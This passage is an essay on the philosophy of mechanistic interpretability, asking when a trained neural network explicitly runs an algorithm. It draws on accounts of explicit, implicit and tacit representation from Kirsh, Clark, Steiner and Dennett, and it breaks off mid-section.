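# When a neural network counts as running an explicit algorithm

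## Functions, algorithms and the parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computing system that turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding numbers. Instead of writing its procedure by hand, engineers use a training process that adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right. Even so, people who study a trained network often describe it as running an algorithm, such as adding two digits and carrying the one, or comparing two shapes. Such a description may be literally true of what happens inside the network, or it may only fit the network's behaviour. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about how to distinguish these two cases in brains. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks, now face the same problem under much better conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*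 (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares these researchers' position to having unlimited experimental access to a brain, since only the computing resources needed to run the tools limit what they can record or change.

### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of units, also called nodes or neurons. Each unit holds a number called its activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has a number called its weight. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

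The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the standard picture of a neural network. Input units take their values from outside, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie in between, usually in layers. One small network in Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, has one input unit, hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit. Even this network has 101 adjustable numbers, counting both weights and biases.

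Training typically starts from random weights. A learning algorithm, most often backpropagation, then gradually adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to the targets. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anything the network has learned in general must therefore be stored in its weights, and its activations must carry any information about the current input.

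### The parts of a transformer

Large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that much of the interpretability literature uses. The text comes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the start of that token's residual stream. Every later layer takes the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

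Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. A head uses separate weights to determine which tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. An MLP layer is closer to the ordinary layers described above. It processes each token's stream separately, typically with four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. At the end, an unembedding step turns the last state of the stream into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers.

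Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction in the stream, meaning a weighted combination of its numbers, is therefore as good a place to look for information as any individual number.

### One function, two algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs but does not specify how to compute the outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing them, with intermediate results. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, illustrates the difference with two formulas, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1). The first doubles the input and then adds two, while the second adds one and then doubles. They are equal for every x, so they define the same function. But for x = 3, the first procedure produces the sequence 3, 6, 8 and the second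 produces 3, 4, 8.

| Input x | Doubling first: 2x | Adding first: x + 1 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

There is also a duller possibility, which is that the system has memorised four answers and has no intermediate result at all.

Both procedures are easy to build by hand in a network with one hidden unit. If the hidden unit has weight 2 and no bias, and the output unit has weight 1 and bias 2, an input of 3 gives a hidden activation of 6 and an output of 8. If the hidden unit instead has weight 1 and bias 1, and the output unit has weight 2 and no bias, the same input gives a hidden activation of 4 and the output is still 8. The two networks can therefore be told apart by looking at the hidden unit. A single output unit with weight 2 and bias 2 could also compute the result in one sum, without a hidden unit.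 No unit would then hold the 6, so it is less clear whether "first double" describes a step.

To tell the two algorithms apart in a trained network, one would have to find a state that stands for 2x (6, when the input is 3) or for x + 1 (4), and show that the later layers compute the output from it. Being able to read the value from a layer is not enough. Morrison and colleagues trained a hundred of the 101-parameter networks on this function and could recover both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer, using only a weighted sum of the activations. This is not very surprising, because both are straight-line functions of the input.

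A stricter test is to change the state and check the output. If the network adds first, changing the 4 to 5 should give 10. If it doubles first, changing the 6 to 7 should give 9. This works in the hand-built networks. In a trained network, the result depends on how researchers have already chosen to translate activations into values. One researcher can read a state as x + 1 = 5 and another can read the same state as 2x = 8, and an output of 10 fits both readings.

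Philosophers have terms for the two ways procedures can be alike. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if each intermediate state of one also has exactly one counterpart in the other and the transitions match. Taken literally, this definition makes even the two formulas strongly equivalent, because each 2x can be paired with the corresponding x + 1 so that the steps line up. The definition therefore needs some limit on which pairings count.

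Buller criticises Flanagan's (1984) treatment of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. These outputs fit the formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, but the programmer then reveals that the last step needlessly adds (2n − n) instead of n. Flanagan would accept both descriptions as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the descriptions are incompatible accounts of which states the machine passes through. This objection seems right if the aim is to understand the machine and not just to predict its answers.

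The line between "same algorithm" and "same function" is not perfectly sharp. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive idea of sameness, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether two particular programs express the same algorithm. A 2025 paper with the same title instead measures the distance between programs that compute the same function. The vagueness does little harm to claims about networks, as long as whoever makes the claim states which intermediate results it requires.

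### Levels, vehicles and codes

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand an information-processing device: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A cash register computes sums, typically with Arabic numerals and the usual rule for carrying. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm on very different hardware. The choice between 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) belongs to the middle level.

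A second distinction is between the content of a representation, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is the state or structure inside the system that carries that content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on interpretability, separates the two and gives the example of an image classifier, in which the content might be a dog's head and the vehicle a unit's activation or a direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, which causes confusion.

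Vehicles can be local or distributed. In a local code, each content has its own unit. In a distributed code, each content involves many units and each unit takes part in many contents. For example, two units with activations 3 and 1 might carry one quantity in their sum, 4, and an unrelated one in their difference, 2. Training by gradient descent (small weight changes that reduce the error) tends to produce overlapping, distributed codes, as Geiger and colleagues recall from the connectionist research of the 1980s. Searching one unit at a time can therefore miss a value that the network encodes.

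### The question in two halves

A network runs a claimed algorithm if it meets two conditions. First, it must contain explicit representations, which are vehicles that carry the algorithm's intermediate values in a form the rest of the network can use without much further computation. Second, the transitions between these vehicles must be the steps of the claimed algorithm. For example, a network that computes 2(x + 1) in this way on input 3 reaches a usable state that carries 4 by adding one, then gets from that state to 8 by doubling.

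A network might represent the number 4 accurately and still get 8 from a memorised table of answers rather than by doubling. What counts as explicit also depends on how the information is represented. Marr pointed out that the numeral 37 shows how a number breaks down into powers of ten, while 100101, the same number in binary, shows how it breaks down into powers of two and makes the tens hard to see.

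A good fit to the outputs does not establish which algorithm a network is running. Buller notes that if one algorithm produces a given set of outputs, indefinitely many do. These algorithms differ in their intermediate states, which the outputs do not show. Testing more inputs can rule out some of them. For example, the input 5 rules out a memorised table that has no entry for it. But no number of inputs can distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), because the two give the same output for every x.

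Buller thinks we can't just prefer the simplest algorithm that fits, and cites an experiment on human memory by Sternberg (1966). Subjects saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that people scan to the end of the list even after they have found the digit, although it would be more efficient to stop. Geiger and colleagues give simplicity more weight, arguing that learning systems under pressure to generalise tend towards compact solutions. That seems a fair reason to test the simple hypothesis first, but it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true of any particular network.

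Morrison and colleagues read Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland and William Ramsey as taking the more radical view that algorithms are useful fictions about brains and networks. On this view, algorithms predict behaviour but get its causes wrong, much as Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy did with the positions of planets.

A description that fits the behaviour seen so far can fail badly on the next case, so a useful fiction may not be enough even for someone who only wants predictions. Flanagan's computer returns its own input for every number from 1 to 5, so an observer who had seen only those would expect a 6 next and get 126. Even algorithms that agree on every input can behave differently when the system is under strain. Suppose that the intermediate value cannot exceed 100. Doubling first then fails at x = 51, while adding first works up to x = 99. Marr noted that different algorithms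 tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance, and he and Tomaso Poggio used evidence of this kind to reject their own first model of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Further training can also reveal such differences, because a change that is small for one algorithm may be large for another. Morrison has built a test based on this.

Geiger and colleagues give an example closer to the practical problem. A learner sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both mismatch. Suppose it succeeds with shapes and faces. If it does so by judging each pair and then comparing the two verdicts, it should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided it can tell them apart. If it fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects. Researchers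 face this problem with nearly every network, because they observe a small sample of its behaviour and want to predict the rest. This prediction also depends on how the network implements the algorithm. The arrows have to produce the same intermediate state that the faces did, and Geiger and colleagues doubt that they will if the proposed vehicles are foreign to the way the system works.

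## Kirsh's and Clark's tests for explicit representation

Intuitively, a system holds a piece of information explicitly if it contains a symbol for it. A note that reads "the key is under the mat" makes the key's location explicit because it has words for the key, the mat and their relation. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two leading defenders of the idea that thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, extended this intuition to minds. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005) calls their position the classical view. On this view, a system explicitly represents a content if a distinct physical unit in it encodes that content through its syntactic features, which are roughly features of its form rather than its meaning. Fodor thinks a thought can cause other thoughts or actions only if the system explicitly represents the thought's content.

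Checking a neural network for a unit that serves as a symbol for an intermediate value does not settle whether the network represents that value explicitly, whether or not the unit is found. The classical view wrongly implies that this check would be enough.

### Why structure is not enough

Suppose someone encrypts the note by replacing every letter with a different one, according to a table. Each letter of the encrypted note still stands for exactly one letter of the original, in the same order. A reader who has memorized the table can learn where the key is almost at once, but a reader without it has to work out the substitution, and would have no realistic chance if the writer had used modern encryption. Both readers see the same marks on the paper, so whether the marks make the key's location explicit must depend on something else.

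Text that isn't secret can also cause this problem. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" is grammatical and uses everyday words. It states that the cat caught the mouse, but most people need a while to work this out because the sentence nests one clause inside another. "The fifth root of 3125" picks out the number 5 just as precisely as the numeral does, but most readers haven't memorised the powers of five and would have to calculate it.

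In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) concluded that explicitness depends on how much work a particular system has to do to get at the information. He writes that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" or otherwise put to use.

### Kirsh's four conditions

Kirsh starts from written language, where the intuition about symbols comes from. Words have a definite location on the page. They mostly keep their meaning when they move to a new context, and that meaning is definite. Finally, people who know the language get the meaning directly, without having to translate. It would be rash to assume that representations in a mind have all of these properties, so he replaces them with four conditions about what a system can do with a symbol. In Steiner's paraphrase, they are:

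1. The vehicles must be easily separable from each other.
2. It must be trivial to identify which symbol something is and what it means.
3. The system must be able to read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever operates on it.
4. The information that a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the set of processes that it activates in constant time.

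Two words printed on top of each other would fail the separability condition for most readers. What counts as a failure is less obvious for a neural network. In the earlier example of two units with activations 3 and 1, neither the sum nor the difference has its own unit. But a later unit with weights 1 and 1 receives 4, and one with weights 1 and −1 receives 2, so a single weighted sum is enough to separate either quantity from the other, which seems easy by any reasonable standard.

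The condition on identity applies to both a symbol's form and its meaning, and a symbol can meet it for one but not the other. A badly written digit that might be a 1 or a 7 fails on form. "The fifth root of 3125" passes on form, since anyone can see which expression it is, but fails on meaning for a reader who has to calculate its value.

In computer science, an operation takes constant time if the number of steps has a fixed upper limit, no matter how large the input or the store of data. Looking up the tenth entry in a table takes constant time if all entries have the same size, because the computer can go straight to it. Searching an unsorted list does not, because a longer list takes longer to search. Sternberg's subjects also took longer over longer lists, so the fact that 7 was on a list would fail the constant-time condition, even if each digit on the list passed it. The requirement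 about attention span excludes symbols too big for the system to take in at once.

Unlike the first three, the fourth condition concerns what information a symbol makes explicit, not just whether it makes any explicit. Euclid's axioms imply Pythagoras's theorem, but nobody would call a list of the axioms an explicit statement of the theorem. According to the condition, this is because a geometer who reads the axioms can immediately do certain things, such as draw a line between two points, but needs a long proof to reach the theorem.

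These conditions move the emphasis from structure to process, but structure still matters. As Steiner reads him, Kirsh thinks a distinct physical vehicle is necessary for explicit information but not sufficient.

### Clark's two dimensions

Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, goes further. In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), he addresses a debate between classicists, who believed that the mind contains an inner symbolic code, and connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks and were happy to do without one. Clark thinks both camps poorly understood codes and symbols because they neglected the role of processing in determining whether a structured code is there at all. He calls this link the "inextricability of code and process".

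For example, one program may read the string 0110 as a single binary number, 6, while another may read it as two two-digit binary numbers, 1 and 2. How many symbols the string contains therefore depends on which program reads it. Conversely, one cannot say whether a program is adding numbers or merely shuffling digits without saying what its inputs encode.

Neural networks gave Clark another reason to give up on the search for symbols. His book *Associative Engines* (1993) describes a network by Jeffrey Elman that reads words one at a time and predicts the next one. The network's internal state for each word depends in large part on the preceding context, so someone looking for its symbol for "dog" would find a different state in every sentence. Steiner explains that representations in such networks lack a definite location, a fixed meaning and a meaning that survives a change of context.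 Availability is the only one of the four properties of written words that remains, so Clark builds his account on it.

He claims that the distinction between implicit and explicit has two dimensions: "ease of usability of information and, second, variety of modes of use". Explicitness therefore comes in degrees along each dimension. Some people can dial a phone number without hesitation when they have the keypad in front of them but cannot say it aloud. Their knowledge of the number is easy to use but only in one way. Someone who can also recite the number, write it down and notice that it resembles a friend's number has the same information in a more explicit form.

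Steiner presents the account as a yes-or-no test, in which a representation is explicit if and only if it can be used easily and in varied ways. This is stronger than Clark's formula, which doesn't say how easy or how varied the use has to be. Deciding whether a particular network meets the test therefore requires choosing a threshold.

*Associative Engines* also uses the second dimension to criticize neural networks. Stich's (1994) review of the book, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark accepts that there is a "dark side" to the way networks mix knowledge with processing. A conventional program can use the same symbols in many different operations because they are separate and stay easy to pick out in new combinations. A network has no obvious way to reuse knowledge like this once it is built into a single procedure. About half of the book looks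 at ways around this problem.

Stich's more basic complaint is that Clark never says what he means by "representation". A network's internal states change gradually during training, and it is unclear when they begin to represent a pattern. If they represent it better as the network becomes more accurate, then representation must come in degrees, which the classical notion doesn't allow. It is also unclear when, if ever, such a network would misrepresent something.

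In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) respond to researchers who wanted to remove internal representations from the study of the mind altogether. They argue that there is a continuum of degrees and types of representation between having them and not having them. Their argument doesn't establish what any given state represents, so Stich's complaint is fair. But his complaint only slightly weakens the account of explicitness, which presupposes that a state carries some information and concerns how usable that information is. A researcher who applies the account needs an independent reason for thinking that a state stands for x + 1 and not for something else.

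### Chalmers's experiment with compressed sentences

Clark drew on work by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had tested whether a network could use information without first turning it back into symbols. *Syntactic transformations on distributed representations* (Chalmers, 1990) used a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network that Jordan Pollack developed for storing structures such as sentences. Its encoder compresses the codes for several words into one pattern of activations, and its decoder recovers them. Training adjusts both until the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. The compressed pattern is as long as the code for a single word, so the encoder can take it as an input again and build up a longer sentence in stages.

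Normally, one would run the decoder to extract the words from such a pattern. Chalmers instead trained a separate transformation network to work directly on the compressed patterns. The network took the pattern for an active sentence, such as "Helen hugs John", and learned to produce the pattern for its passive version, "John is hugged by Helen". He used the decoder only afterwards, to find out which sentence the new pattern stood for.

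How well this worked depended on which sentences the encoder had already learned. In one version of the experiment, according to a later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers trained the RAAM on all the sentences but trained the transformation network on only some of the active-passive pairs. The transformation network got every remaining test sentence right. When he trained the RAAM on a random sample of the sentences, it had a limited ability to encode and decode the others. The perfect score therefore applies only to new transformations of sentences that the encoder already handled. The later paper argues that the main problem was Chalmers's choice of codes for individual words, not the RAAM design, and reports 100% generalisation with different codes.

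This example supports Clark. No separable part of the compressed pattern represents "Helen", so a search for symbols would find nothing. Even so, another network can directly use the information about who hugged whom. The transformation network may partly separate the words in its own internal steps, but it doesn't need the decoder to unpack the sentence.

The experiment demonstrates ease of use better than variety, since turning active sentences into passive ones is only one use. The course notes *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describe several other networks that take the same kind of code as input. Some are detectors, including one for reflexive sentences. Another decodes all the words of a sentence at once. Its designers trained it on the codes for 50 sentences and tested it on the codes for 50 others, all of which the RAAM had already learned to encode. It got 81% of the test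 sentences completely right, and most of its errors replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb. Another network turns "A chases B" into "B flees A". Each of these networks needed its own training, so the codes were not available for every use from the start, but quite different processes could learn to use them, which is what Clark's second dimension is about.

### One layer, two readers

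The tests can give different results for the same network state. In Geiger and colleagues' task, a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both match or both mismatch. Suppose the network has a hidden layer with two units. Unit a is 1 if the left pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and unit b does the same for the right pair. Together, these activations determine whether the pairs are alike, but whether that information is explicit depends on what reads it.

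Let the first reader be a single unit that computes a weighted sum, ua + vb + c, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. It can detect whether the left pair matches, for example with u = 1, v = 0 and c = −0.5, and whether both pairs match, with u = 1, v = 1 and c = −1.5. But no choice of weights lets it detect whether the pairs are alike. The unit would have to output yes when both activations are 0, so c would have to be above zero, and when both are 1, so u + v + c would have to be above zero. Adding these conditions gives u + v + 2c > 0. The unit would also have to output no when only one activation is 1, so neither u + c nor v + c could be above zero. Adding these gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

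Now suppose the second reader has two ReLU units of its own. One computes ReLU(a − b) and the other computes ReLU(b − a). An output unit subtracts both results from 1.

| Left pair (a) | Right pair (b) | a − b after ReLU | b − a after ReLU | Output: alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the classical view, the hidden layer makes the two separate verdicts explicit, because each has its own unit, but not whether the pairs are alike. Kirsh's approach also takes the readers into account. Both readers can get each separate verdict with one weighted sum, but only the second can tell whether the pairs are alike, and it needs an additional layer to do so. On Clark's dimensions, the likeness of the pairs is less explicit than the separate verdicts, because it takes more work to use and fewer processes can use it.

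A third process might have no connection from the hidden layer. Without that connection, it couldn't read even the separate verdicts, although their format is one that practically any unit could use. Clark's measure doesn't distinguish a missing connection from a difficult format, because either one reduces the number of processes that can use the information. The difference matters to someone trying to understand a network. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to read a value from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the format is easy for the probe to read, but it doesn't show that anything in the network reads the value. This is why Morrison and colleagues could recover both x + 1 and 2x from every hidden layer without learning which one the network used.

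### Whose reader, and how fast?

One worry about these tests is that almost any information counts as explicit if the reader is powerful enough. A good image classifier can detect a dog from a photograph's pixels in a fraction of a second, but it would be odd to say that the pixels represent the dog explicitly. If they did, a network would never need to compute anything, because everything it worked out would already be explicit in its input.

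Part of the answer is to count only the system's own processes as readers, which excludes probes and other research tools. When the question is whether a network runs a particular algorithm, we can be more specific, because the algorithm determines which process is the reader. If a network is supposed to compute 2(x + 1) by adding first, the reader of x + 1 is whatever part of the network does the doubling. Only that part has to be able to use the value easily.

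Running an algorithm therefore doesn't require variety of use, Clark's second dimension. A network could run the algorithm even if only the doubling step read x + 1. Variety matters because it affects whether the network could use the value in another task.

Kirsh's requirement of constant time is more of a problem because, if time is measured in layers, it excludes nothing that a feedforward network computes in a single pass. Signals in such a network pass through the layers in one direction without loops, so every input goes through the same number of layers. GPT-3, for example, uses the same layers for an easy prediction as for a hard one.

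The requirement looks too strict for language. People generally take longer to read longer sentences, so hardly any sentence would count as explicit as a whole. This is a problem because written sentences were the original model for explicitness. Even if each word passes the test, only the whole sentence contains the information that, for example, the cat caught the mouse.

The best response is probably to drop the sharp limit and keep the underlying idea that information is more explicit the less computation a system needs to extract it. For a neural network, one could count the layers between a state and its use, or the units in the smallest reader that can extract the information. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but a researcher can state one in advance, for example that a value counts as explicit if the next step can get it with a single weighted sum. Comparisons don't need a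 cut-off. In the two-pair network, each separate verdict is more explicit than the likeness of the pairs, whether one counts layers or units.

### Steiner's case for distinct vehicles

Steiner thinks the approach is wrong to put use before physical presence. His position is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical view, because he agrees that explicit information has to be present in a distinct form. But he finds it implausible that the brain stores contents in stable, separate symbols, and he points out that knowledge in the connections between neurons can influence thinking without appearing as a symbol. He makes three objections to accounts like Clark's.

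Steiner first argues that ease of access and variety of use are properties of the system's abilities, not of the vehicle. An account based on them therefore explains which representations a system can access but leaves open how the system represents the content. Clark's point about code and process directly answers this argument. If nothing counts as a vehicle until some process treats it as one, we cannot describe the vehicle before specifying the process that reads it. Steiner himself quotes an earlier text by Stich, which holds that the syntactic properties of a brain state depend on how it interacts causally with other states.

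Steiner's next objection concerns modules, which are parts of a mind that work largely in isolation. The early stages of vision may contain a state that carries the position of an edge and that only the next stage of vision can read. Steiner thinks this state should count as explicit because it is physically present and has effects, but the yes-or-no version of Clark's account excludes it because it has only one use. He is right about that version, but if explicitness comes in degrees, the state scores high on ease and low on variety. An algorithm needs only one reader for each intermediate value, so a state inside a module can still serve as a step in one.

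Steiner also objects that these accounts blur the difference between information that a system could access and information that it is accessing now. For example, someone can know the capital of France all day but rarely think about it. Steiner reads Clark as saying that knowledge in a network's connections can be explicit even when the network isn't using it, as long as it would be easy to use. This seems to be a gap in the accounts, but for algorithms it is easy to fill by requiring that an explicit intermediate value be present in the current activations. An algorithm's intermediate results change with the input, while a trained network's weights normally don't. Whether a network can follow a rule that exists only in its weights is a question about tacit knowledge.

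By Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if and only if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. A distinct structure's neurons may be scattered, and each may also belong to other structures that carry content. But if two contents have exactly the same active units at the same time, he says, one cannot assign a single content to the structure, so neither content is explicit.

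This exclusion looks like a mistake for artificial networks. In the example of two units with activations 3 and 1, the representations of the sum and the difference overlap completely in Steiner's sense, because they use the same units at the same moment, so by his definition neither 4 nor 2 is explicit. Yet one later unit can read the sum and another can read the difference, each in a single step and without interference. One could rescue the definition by treating a direction in activation space, instead of a set of units, as the distinct structure. But one direction is more relevant than the countless others only because some later process reads it, so the definition would again depend on a reader. Steiner comes close to conceding this when he says that one recognises a vehicle among the firing neurons by its functional role.

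*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a middle position. It keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree, and it supports its three conditions with psychological research, including studies by the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. A similar standard seems most useful for deciding whether a network runs an explicit algorithm. Under it, the network must have a current state that carries the intermediate value, and the next step must be able to use that state with little further computation.

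### States that many processes can use

When Clark was writing, researchers had small networks to test these ideas on, but there is now some evidence from a large language model. In July 2026, Anthropic published research comparing some internal states of its Claude language models to the thoughts that people can consciously access. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains the comparison using ordinary brain activity. People cannot observe the processes that adjust their posture while they read, but they can describe an image that comes to mind and use it in deliberate reasoning.

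*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) takes its central idea from global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain puts it in a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. The paper examines whether the model has a set of states that work in a similar way, but takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

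To find such states, Gurnee and colleagues developed a method that they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and E stands for an average over token positions and a thousand text samples. Combining this matrix with the model's unembedding step gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. A state that points strongly in the direction for "done" is one that, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to say "done" now or later. The averaging is important, because it separates a general readiness to say a word from whatever happens to lead to that word in one particular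 text.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted to five in its answer, the lens's top words for its internal states included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

By design, the lens finds states that the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can also call up these states when instructed to, reason with them internally and apply them flexibly in different tasks. The lens's directions also interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, both in the layers that write to them and in the layers that read from them. When the researchers suppressed these states, the model could still produce fluent text and parse its input, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning.

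The paper's own framework is global workspace theory, so the link to Clark is an inference from its findings. But the findings are close to what his account would lead one to look for. The states seem to rank high on both of his dimensions, because many different processes can use them and the later layers can do so without first converting them into another format. They are overlapping directions in the residual stream, more numerous than the stream's dimensions, and not symbols of the kind Fodor had in mind.

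One reason for caution is that the research comes from the company that makes the model. It did have some outside input. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe discussing the work over several rounds with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and say the report changed partly in response to their questions. Another reason is that the method is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues note that the basic version only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept that doesn't appear in the lens may therefore still be in the network.

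Most of what the model represents lies outside this set of states, and the model still produced fluent speech despite the suppression, which shows that it relies heavily on the other states. On Clark's scale, a state that only one process can use is less explicit than one that many can use, but it may be entirely explicit for the process that reads it. A step in an algorithm could therefore depend on a value that the model can neither report nor use for anything else.

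## Rules that shape behaviour without being stored

An algorithm consists of values and rules for getting from one value to the next, and a system can contain the values without storing the rules. Given an input of 3, the hand-built network that computes 2(x + 1) by adding first produces 4 and then 8, but no part of it stores the instruction "add one, then double". It adds one because the hidden unit has a bias of 1, and doubles because the connection to the output has a weight of 2.

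Every system has to follow some rules without storing them. If a network stored all its rules and looked them up, it would need a further rule for looking them up and applying them. That rule would have to work without a lookup, or the regress would never end. It is hard to tell a rule that shapes what a system does from one that merely fits its behaviour. For example, a thrown ball's motion fits an equation, but it would be strange to say that the ball knows the equation.

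### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay from the early 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett divided representations into three kinds. Spitzer (2016) explains and defends the essay in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. For example, a chess program represents a position explicitly if it records which piece stands on which square.

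A system implicitly represents anything that follows logically from what it represents explicitly. If it stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never derived this.

Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2, but it has no entry for that sum and doesn't derive the answer from stored axioms. Its engineers built circuits that behave as the rules of arithmetic require. The calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but its rules are tacit, as in the hand-built network. If a calculator looked up each sum in a table instead, the table's entries would be explicit.

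It is debatable whether tacit representation should be called "representation". Spitzer thinks it should. She relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a representation must carry information about something and have the function of carrying it. She argues that the calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic, and that the engineers gave them that function. But engineers also design rubber bands to stretch when pulled, so her argument seems to imply that a rubber band tacitly represents how to stretch. For questions about algorithms, it is safer to ask what a structure causes than whether it is a representation.

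### A chess program that likes to move its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But no data structure in the rival program explicitly represented that goal. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could act on such a goal without storing it.

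The least interesting possibility is that the program contains a general instruction to bring out its highest-rated piece, and creates the goal "deploy the queen" while it is playing. The goal would then be explicit, although nobody would find it by reading the program.

The program might instead consider its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and stop as soon as it finds a good enough move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reject the moves of its lesser pieces and bring its queen out too early. Here the tendency comes from the order of the steps.

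The program's habit of bringing out its queen could also come partly from its opponents. If the program has weak tactics for controlling the centre, good players will respond in similar ways, and it may often have to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to his house only in combination with the streets and the parked cars.

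Finally, even if the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins denies that the chess system believes it should do so. The system represents the position on the board and can reason from it, but it merely executes the instruction. It can't use the instruction as a premise or revise it in light of evidence. The program's text may be on a disk, but it is the software running the program that reads it, not the chess system.

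The same reasoning applies to neural networks. A network's weights are numbers in a file. The software that does the multiplications reads them, but that doesn't mean the network itself does.

These four chess systems would lose their queens in much the same way, but they would need different repairs. Deleting the instruction about the queen would fix the last system. Fixing the first would require changing a general instruction that also governs the other pieces. The other two have no instruction to bring out a strong piece, so fixing them would require changing the scoring in one and the tactics for the centre in the other.

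### Competence theories and rogue models

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) asks how a theory of what a system can do relates to the processing inside it. For Clark, a competence theory describes the structure of a solution to a problem. It specifies more than the function the system computes but less than a particular algorithm, so many algorithms can fit it. The school method of addition, for instance, requires working column by column and carrying, but leaves open whether to get 7 + 5 by counting or from memory.

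Classical cognitive science expects processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory. The standard connectionist view, which Clark takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and calls "Newtonian", holds that it depends on neither. Newton's laws predict everyday motion very well even though the underlying physics is different. Similarly, a competence theory can describe an idealised part of a network's behaviour without producing it.

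Clark contrasts this with "rogue" models. A rogue model has two systems, or two aspects of a single system, and one of them does embody the knowledge in the competence theory.

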